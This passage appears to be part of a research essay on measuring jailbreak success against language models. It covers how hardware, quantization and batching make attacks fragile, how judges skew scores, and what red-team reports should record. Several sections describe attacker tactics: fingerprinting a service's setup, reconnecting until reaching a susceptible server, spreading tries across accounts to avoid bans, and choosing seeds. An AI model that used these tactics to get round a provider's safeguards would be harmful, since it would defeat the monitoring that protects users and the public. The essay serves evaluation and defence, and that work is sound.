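Anyone who runs a model with published weights chooses the configuration, so X works 95% of the time from the first try. The configuration matters much less for attacks that weren't tuned to one format. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran Greedy Coordinate Gradient against Llama 3.1 8B and counted a success if the prompt from any round worked. The success rate was 77% in BF16 and 71% in INT8. That gap may be noise, since they calculate that a 50% rate measured on 150 requests is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction.

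On a commercial service, the provider chooses the configuration, which can change between requests. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) shows that GPT-4.1's token probabilities for a one-letter prompt varied over two weeks, and notes that such services are likely to send successive requests to different GPUs. *The Great Pretender* (2026) reports a test that sent each prompt ten times to two Claude models at temperature 0. The exact-match rate was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

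This evidence makes it more plausible that requests go to random servers than to a fixed one, although a service may keep a conversation on one machine to reuse stored results. But variation between servers helps an attacker only when the model's leading candidates for the next token are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* found that numerical noise significantly affected tokens with probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but had a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

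Attackers can sometimes work out the configuration from a model's outputs. In *Hardware and Software Platform Inference*, Zhang, Foerster and colleagues (2024) mainly used output probabilities to do this. With full access to the model, they told GPUs apart with 83.9% to 100% accuracy. Without it, they did up to three times better than guessing in some tests. With image classifiers, they couldn't distinguish an RTX 8000 from an RTX 2080 Ti because the two chips calculated identically. An attack that depends on rounding would work equally well on both, so the attacker wouldn't need to tell them apart.

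In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) used only the text of a model's answers to infer which setup it was running on. Some of their prompts are yes-or-no questions on which the model is nearly undecided. When they asked whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup, the same model gave "Yes" a probability of 37.8% on one setup and 56.2% on another. The researchers trained classifiers on answers from 30 combinations of engine, attention routine (the software for one of the model's main operations) and GPU.

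| Component | Guessing | Temperature 0 | Temperature 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engine | 25% | 100% | 76% |
| Attention routine | 17% | 100% | 46% |
| GPU | 33% | 100% | 58% |

At temperature 0, as few as 113 prompts were enough. At temperature 0.9, the figures come from 50 answers to each prompt. The attacker also has to build a copy of every candidate setup beforehand, which Wimbauer and colleagues consider infeasible for proprietary systems from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

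Under random routing, identifying the server may not be worth the trouble. An attacker who keeps sending X needs about 21 tries on average, while 113 identification prompts would be scattered over many servers and wouldn't identify any of them. Identification is more useful when a session stays on one server. The prompts are harmless, so an attacker can leave the wrong server before sending anything suspicious. The attacker can also use identification to learn which configuration to search against in the first place.

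An attacker may also be able to influence the arithmetic. *Leak Your Data Across the Batch* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) studies engines that set one quantization scale for a whole batch, so that one user's request affects the rounding of another's. An attacker could control much of that rounding by filling most of a batch with copies of one request. The paper uses this effect to recover other users' data, not to jailbreak a model, and predicts that mixed hardware and software will make it harder to exploit on real services. Engines that set the scale separately for each token avoid the problem.

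### When identical requests get identical answers

Providers can remove batching noise by using batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab's original post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that the usual kernels already give the same result for the same batch. But a small batch leaves parts of the chip idle, so the software splits each long sum into more pieces to keep them busy, which changes the order of addition. Only matrix multiplication, attention and a normalisation step need batch-invariant kernels, because the other operations don't involve long sums.

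According to the forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and a single answer with batch-invariant ones. Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same answer across different hardware or software versions, so an attack can still work on one type of chip and fail on another.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used engine, adopted the method. In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as the standard settings. Their system keeps the fast kernels, fixes only the choices that an engine would otherwise base on the batch, and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. *BlockLock* (2026) fixes the shape of the batch instead and adds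 5.4% to 6.9%. Speed is therefore becoming a weaker reason to tolerate batching noise. Xin and colleagues also found that, with SGLang's standard settings, a change in load alone altered the answers to 33 of 1,319 mathematics problems.

Repeatable outputs make testing much easier. Under greedy decoding, one try is enough to show whether a prompt works in a given configuration, and a company can reproduce an outside researcher's report. But repeatability also helps attackers. Suppose a suffix works at a third of the batch sizes that a service uses. With batch-invariant kernels, it will work either every time or never, depending on how the fixed order of addition breaks the tie. The attacker can reuse and share a suffix that works, but has to change the text of one that fails, since resending it would give the same result. Having to change the text is only a modest obstacle, because Best-of-N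 still worked at temperature 0 on every model tested.

With random sampling, batch-invariant kernels fix the probabilities but not the draws. If the service lets users set the seed, an attacker could try different seeds until Y succeeds, which would take about 20 tries on average. The attacker could then share the prompt and that seed, and Y would work every time on any server with the same configuration. A provider could prevent this by using fixed seeds only in its own tests.

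### What failed tries cost

The repeated-attempt formula treats failures as free. On a private copy of a model they cost only computing time, but on a commercial service each one may alert the provider. If the provider bans an account with probability *d* after each failed try, the chance of a success before the ban is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

The table applies this to Y, with invented values for *d*.

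| Chance of a ban after each failed try | One account | Five accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 51% | 97% |
| 20% | 21% | 69% |
| 50% | 10% | 39% |

Even a modest chance of a ban reduces what an attacker can achieve with one account. The attacker can recover much of that loss by using extra accounts if the provider can't link them, and Wimbauer and colleagues warn that the same is true of per-user request limits. Thousands of near-identical harmful requests should be easy to notice, so Best-of-N's results at 10,000 tries apply more to private copies and poorly monitored services than to a provider that monitors its traffic.

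The chance of at least one success is the right measure only when one answer is enough to do harm. Suppose instead that a weapons project needs answers to 20 questions, and that X and Y both work on any of them. Y takes about 20 tries per answer, or 400 in total, and the model refuses nearly all of them, which the provider might notice. X takes about 420 tries in total if every request goes to a random server.

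If each session stays on one server, however, the attacker can open new sessions until X works, which takes about 21 tries, and then get the other 19 answers in about 20 more. Keeping users on one server therefore cuts the work by about nine-tenths for an attacker who reconnects, although it protects against one who never does.

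## What a red-team score should record

Attacks X and Y have almost the same average success rate, so they would look alike in most red-team reports, even though X nearly always works on a few servers and Y occasionally works on all of them. Success rates from different studies are also hard to compare, even for attacks that aren't fragile.

### Two survival rates that don't match

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft Research argue that red-team studies often compare results that don't measure the same thing. They liken this to calling a new drug better because more patients survived two years on it than survived three years on the old one.

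One of their examples is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which only changes the decoding settings, scored 89%, while Greedy Coordinate Gradient scored 31%. But Generation Exploitation sampled eight answers at each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the best of those 392 answers for the judge. Greedy Coordinate Gradient got one answer, from the suffix it had reached after 500 rounds. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance (1 − 0.99³⁹²) of working at least once in 392 tries, so the two scores are very weak evidence of which attack is better.

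To test whether the 49 settings caused the high score, Chouldechova and colleagues sampled 49 answers at each one. The success rate of a single answer stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures. The share of requests with at least one success rose with temperature, because more requests went from practically no chance of success per answer to a small chance, which becomes large over 49 tries. The apparent weakness to particular settings came mostly from combining random settings with many tries.

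They also sent Llama 2 7B each unaltered harmful request 50 times, at the very high temperature of 2.0, and at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had scored 88% with about as many tries. The two studies used different judges, so the five-point gap means little, but a jailbreak's score is weak evidence that the jailbreak helps unless it clearly beats plain repetition.

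The choice of requests matters too. That earlier study used 160 supposedly harmful requests, and models answered 31% to 52% of them without a jailbreak. One was for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues thought only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model may well be about as likely to answer requests like these as to refuse them, so a test set full of them could also exaggerate how many outcomes change with the chip or batch size.

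The judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer counts as a success, adds its own errors. If α is the true success rate,

reported rate = (share of successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two models on which attacks succeed for half the requests, and a judge that is right about 80% of the answers from each. The reported attack success rates can still be 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones on the first model, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second. The same could happen with two copies of one model. If an INT4 copy writes repetitive or broken text, the judge may make different mistakes on it than on the BF16 copy, and part of the measured difference in safety would then come from the judge's errors.

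### The same answers, different judges

Several studies in 2026 measured how much a red-team score depends on the judge. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only five developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. The study then applied eight judges from these papers to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models to Greedy Coordinate Gradient prompts.

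Llama 2 was easier to break than Llama 3 according to the HarmBench classifier (success rates of 4.4% and 1.9%), but harder according to OpenAI's moderation tool (3.5% and 7.7%). A single human reader found little difference (4.2% and 5.0%). The moderation tool flagged 34 Llama 3 answers that the reader did not count as successes, and 32 of them were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench gap was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

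All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 answers that the human reader had counted as successes. The judges did agree on large differences between attacks. All eight scored a much stronger attack, which removes the model's internal tendency to refuse, at least 58 points above Greedy Coordinate Gradient. Differences between chips or batch sizes are usually a few points at most, small enough that changing the judge can reverse the result.

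The gap can be far larger when a judge checks only for refusal phrases. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by that standard, but 2.7% of the time with an AI judge that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. In 31 of 50 answers, one model only translated the request back into English. The two procedures may have selected different answers to score, so the choice of judge may not explain the whole gap.

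Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied Garak, a widely used program that sends a model a large set of standard attacks. They kept the answers fixed and replaced Garak's default judges, most of which match patterns in the text, with an AI judge. The old and new judges disagreed on more than 5% of answers in 22 of 25 attack categories, and on more than half in six of those 22. The uncertainty in the reported success rates reached 33 percentage points in either direction. Switching to a newer judge doesn't always help, since in four of the 22 categories the old one agreed more often with an independent AI verifier.

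Small disagreements between judges grow when a score counts any success in many tries. Biroli had two judges score the same 12 million answers from one model, and their scores gave success rates of 4.4% and 0.3% per answer. If all requests were equally hard, the chances of at least one success in 100 tries would be 99% and 26%.

### Five rules for X and Y

Even if the judge is perfect and the tester knows exactly how X and Y behave, there are at least five reasonable ways to score them, and each suits a different view of fragile attacks.

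| Rule | X | Y | View it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success at all | Yes | Yes | One failure is enough |
| Rate on the tester's own setup | 95% or 0% | 5% | None in particular |
| Rate weighted by traffic | 4.75% | 5% | Only ordinary conditions count |
| Rate in the worst configuration | 95% | 5% | Dependence on a configuration can be worse |
| Tries for a 95% chance of at least one success | 62 on random servers, 1 on a susceptible server | 59 | Fragility lowers severity |

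Recording any success is right when someone has claimed that a failure is impossible. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red-teaming, as a source of examples rather than measurements. But the rule can't rank two attacks, and almost any model will fail it if testers keep going long enough. It also drops the requirement that the failure be reproducible, which the strict view depends on.

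The success rate on the tester's own setup is the easiest to measure and the worst for X. A tester whose machine matches a randomly chosen server has a 5% chance of reporting that X almost always works and a 95% chance of reporting that it never does, and neither report would indicate that the other result was possible. Recording this rate makes sense only if the tester's setup is the one people actually use.

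Weighting by traffic gives the best estimate of how often an attacker who can't choose a server will succeed on one try. But it gives X and Y the same score, which understates how often X succeeds for an attacker who can reconnect until they reach the right server. For a model with published weights, the usage shares are unknown because nobody counts how many people run each quantized file.

X stands out under the worst-configuration rule, but it would score the same 95% whether the susceptible servers carried half the traffic or one request in a million. Chance can also easily inflate the score. Suppose a tester tries Y 20 times in each of 20 configurations, and its true success rate is 5% in all of them. There is still a 79% chance that at least one configuration will show a rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore rerun the worst configuration and report only the results of the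 new tries.

The effort an attack takes is closest to what an attacker cares about, but it depends heavily on what the attacker can do. X takes 62 tries or one, and no number is enough if every try goes to the same unsuitable server. Tries are also a poor unit, because a round of gradient search takes far more computation than sending a message. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) therefore measures the total computation an attack uses. It found that gradient attacks took much more computation against larger models, but that larger models offered minimal protection against templates that take little computation. A count of tries would have hidden this difference. Even when an attack takes little effort, the answer it produces may not be harmful.

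A tester doesn't have to choose among these rules. Publishing the number of tries and successes in each configuration, and each configuration's share of traffic if known, lets readers calculate the first four. The fifth also requires knowing how the service assigns requests. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* likewise recommends reporting compliance, harm, cost and sensitivity to configuration separately, and cites a proposal by Maple, Kumar and Tapwal to publish the distribution of success rates instead of the rate in a single configuration.

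### Ten lucky prompts in a thousand

A search can produce high success rates even if none of the prompts it finds works reliably. Suppose a program tries 1,000 prompts once each, and each has a 1% chance of working. About ten will work. If the tester publishes those ten with the results of that single try, each will show a 100% success rate, even though it will fail 99% of the time when retried.

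The first success can't count as evidence, because it is the reason the prompt is on the list, but fresh tries can. If each of the ten prompts gets ten more tries, a prompt that works 1% of the time has only a 0.4% chance of succeeding twice or more, while one that works half the time has a 99% chance. These hundred extra tries would expose nearly all the lucky prompts and take little compute compared with the search that found them.

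Rerunning an attack on the same machine cannot show whether it worked only because of how that machine rounds numbers. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 candidates, each so close to a tie that the numerical configuration alone decides the result, and each works in a random 1% of configurations. On a frozen setup with greedy decoding, about ten will work, and they will keep working every time the tester reruns them. In a new configuration, each of those ten has about a 1% chance of working. Only a configuration that the search never used can reveal this, so the tester should set some aside before starting.

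A handful of held-out configurations supports only a modest claim. If an attack works in all *n* of them, chosen at random from those in use, the tester can be 95% confident only that it fails in no more than

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

of the rest. That is 45% for five configurations and 14% for 20. And once the tester has used a configuration to improve the attack, it no longer counts as held out.

Agnihotri and colleagues' INT4 suffix suggests how large this inflation can be, though for requests rather than configurations. The gap between the two copies was almost twice as large on the requests used for tuning as on new ones.

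The ten successes could also be the judge's mistakes. If none of the 1,000 candidates works but the judge wrongly flags 1% of the answers, the list will still have about ten entries. A search that uses the judge's score to choose its next step will tend to find more of these mistakes, since they look like progress. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) deals with this by using one fast scorer to guide the attack and a separate panel of five AI models from different companies to check the results. An attempt counts only if at least four of the five rate the answer as genuinely harmful. This filters out judging errors but not lucky draws, so successful attacks still need to be rerun.

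### What current scoring programmes record

FAR.AI's leaderboard, launched in July 2026, ranks models by the cost of finding a reliable jailbreak. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it works on at least 75% of the requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or hacking. They built 1,500 attacks by combining known techniques and tested them in three stages. In each area, an attack first had to work on four of eight requests, then on half of 24 new ones, and finally on 75% of the full set of 72.

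These stages are very good at removing lucky finds. An attack that works 5% of the time, like Y, has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of passing the first stage. X would almost certainly fail too if its requests went to random servers, but it would probably pass all three stages if every request reached a susceptible one. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to dependable attacks, and a model could do well on it while remaining open to both X and Y.

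Finding a universal jailbreak cost about $58 on average for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimate with 95% confidence that finding one with their method, if it exists, would cost more than $14,200. The figures depend on how cost is defined. For hacking requests, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) gives $24 for Grok 4.5, based on the average. The technical report also calculates the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak and wants to be sure of it. Telling an 85% success rate from a 75% one takes 103 tests. The cost is then $206 if the attacker screens the candidates first, and $954 otherwise. The models rank in the same order either way.

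FAR.AI checked its automated judge against 600 human labels. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so the number of jailbreaks is more likely too low than too high. Timm and colleagues also break these errors down by subject and, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend, by model.

The leaderboard records the week of testing, the reasoning level and the maximum answer length for each model. Testers reached all the models through the companies' own services, where an outsider can't fix the chip, the batch size or the number format. The scores therefore describe whatever mix of hardware and settings each company was running that week. They are fair for comparing products, but they can't show whether a particular jailbreak depended on the hardware.

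Gray Swan's *Agent Red-Teaming Leaderboard* uses a simpler measure, the number of successful attacks divided by the number of chats. In a version that covers models from 2024 and 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on had the lowest rate, with 1,636 successes in 112,513 chats, or 1.45%. The same model without reasoning has its own entry, but the table has no column for any other part of the configuration. X and Y would again look nearly the same. The rate also depends on who attacked each model and how hard they tried, and some models' rates are too close to rank reliably. OpenAI's o3 scored 2.45% on 14,724 chats, give or take about 0.25 percentage points, and four other models fall within that range.

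MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks, uses a "Resilience Gap", which Goel, Parrish and colleagues define in *AILuminate Security* as the share of safe responses to ordinary test requests minus the share of safe responses under attack. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* emphasises that both shares use the same evaluation criteria, which removes one of the faults that Chouldechova and colleagues describe.

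But the subtraction can hide a configuration that is weak with or without the attack, so a reader needs both rates for each copy. In Agnihotri and colleagues' tests, as scored by a model judge, the INT4 copy of Qwen3-4B complied with 44.13% of harmful requests without the suffix and 46.24% with it. Its gap of about two points would make it look resilient, even though it complied with almost half the harmful requests either way. The BF16 copy became slightly safer under the same attack, so its gap would be negative.

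### What a report of a fragile attack needs

Reports tend to leave out failures, but where a fragile attack fails is as much a part of the finding as where it works. With random sampling, 50 refusals in a row from the BF16 copy don't show that the attack never works there, because an attack with a 5% success rate would fail 50 times in a row 8% of the time. It takes 59 straight failures to rule out a 5% rate with 95% confidence, and 299 to rule out 1%. Under greedy decoding on a frozen setup, one failure is enough to show that the attack doesn't work on that setup.

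Recording the judge's instructions is as important as recording its name. Wan and colleagues got a success rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or higher on a five-point scale as successes, and 1.3% when they counted only the 5s in the same set of scores. They recommend that researchers say whether success means following the request or producing something that could cause harm, and check the judge against a small human-labelled sample.

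*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* lists many details to publish, including numerical precision, random seeds, stopping rules and failed calls. For a fragile attack, another tester needs at least the following.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Model version, number format, quantization method, chip, engine and batch size, as far as the tester can see them | An INT4 failure may not appear in BF16, and X works only on some servers |
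| System prompt, decoding settings and seed | In Park and colleagues' tests, changing only the system prompt raised one attack's success rate from 2% to 58% |
| Tries and successes in every configuration tested, including those where the attack failed | X and Y have almost the same average, and 50 failures don't rule out a 5% success rate |
| Number of candidates searched, and the rule for stopping | About ten of 1,000 nearly useless prompts will work once |
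| Results of fresh tries, and of configurations that the search didn't use | Reruns expose lucky draws, and new configurations expose lucky rounding |
| Definition of success, the judge's version, instructions and cutoff, and its error rate in each configuration | A judge that is right 80% of the time can turn two equal rates into 46% and 60% |
| Results of sending the unaltered request just as many times | Plain repetition reached 83% on Llama 2 7B |
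| How the service assigns requests to servers, and each configuration's share of use, if known | Fifty tries with X succeed at least once 91% of the time on random servers and 5% of the time on a single one |

An outside researcher can't fill in every row for a commercial service, but writing "unknown" is more useful than leaving a blank, because the next tester will then know that a failed rerun may have used a different setup.
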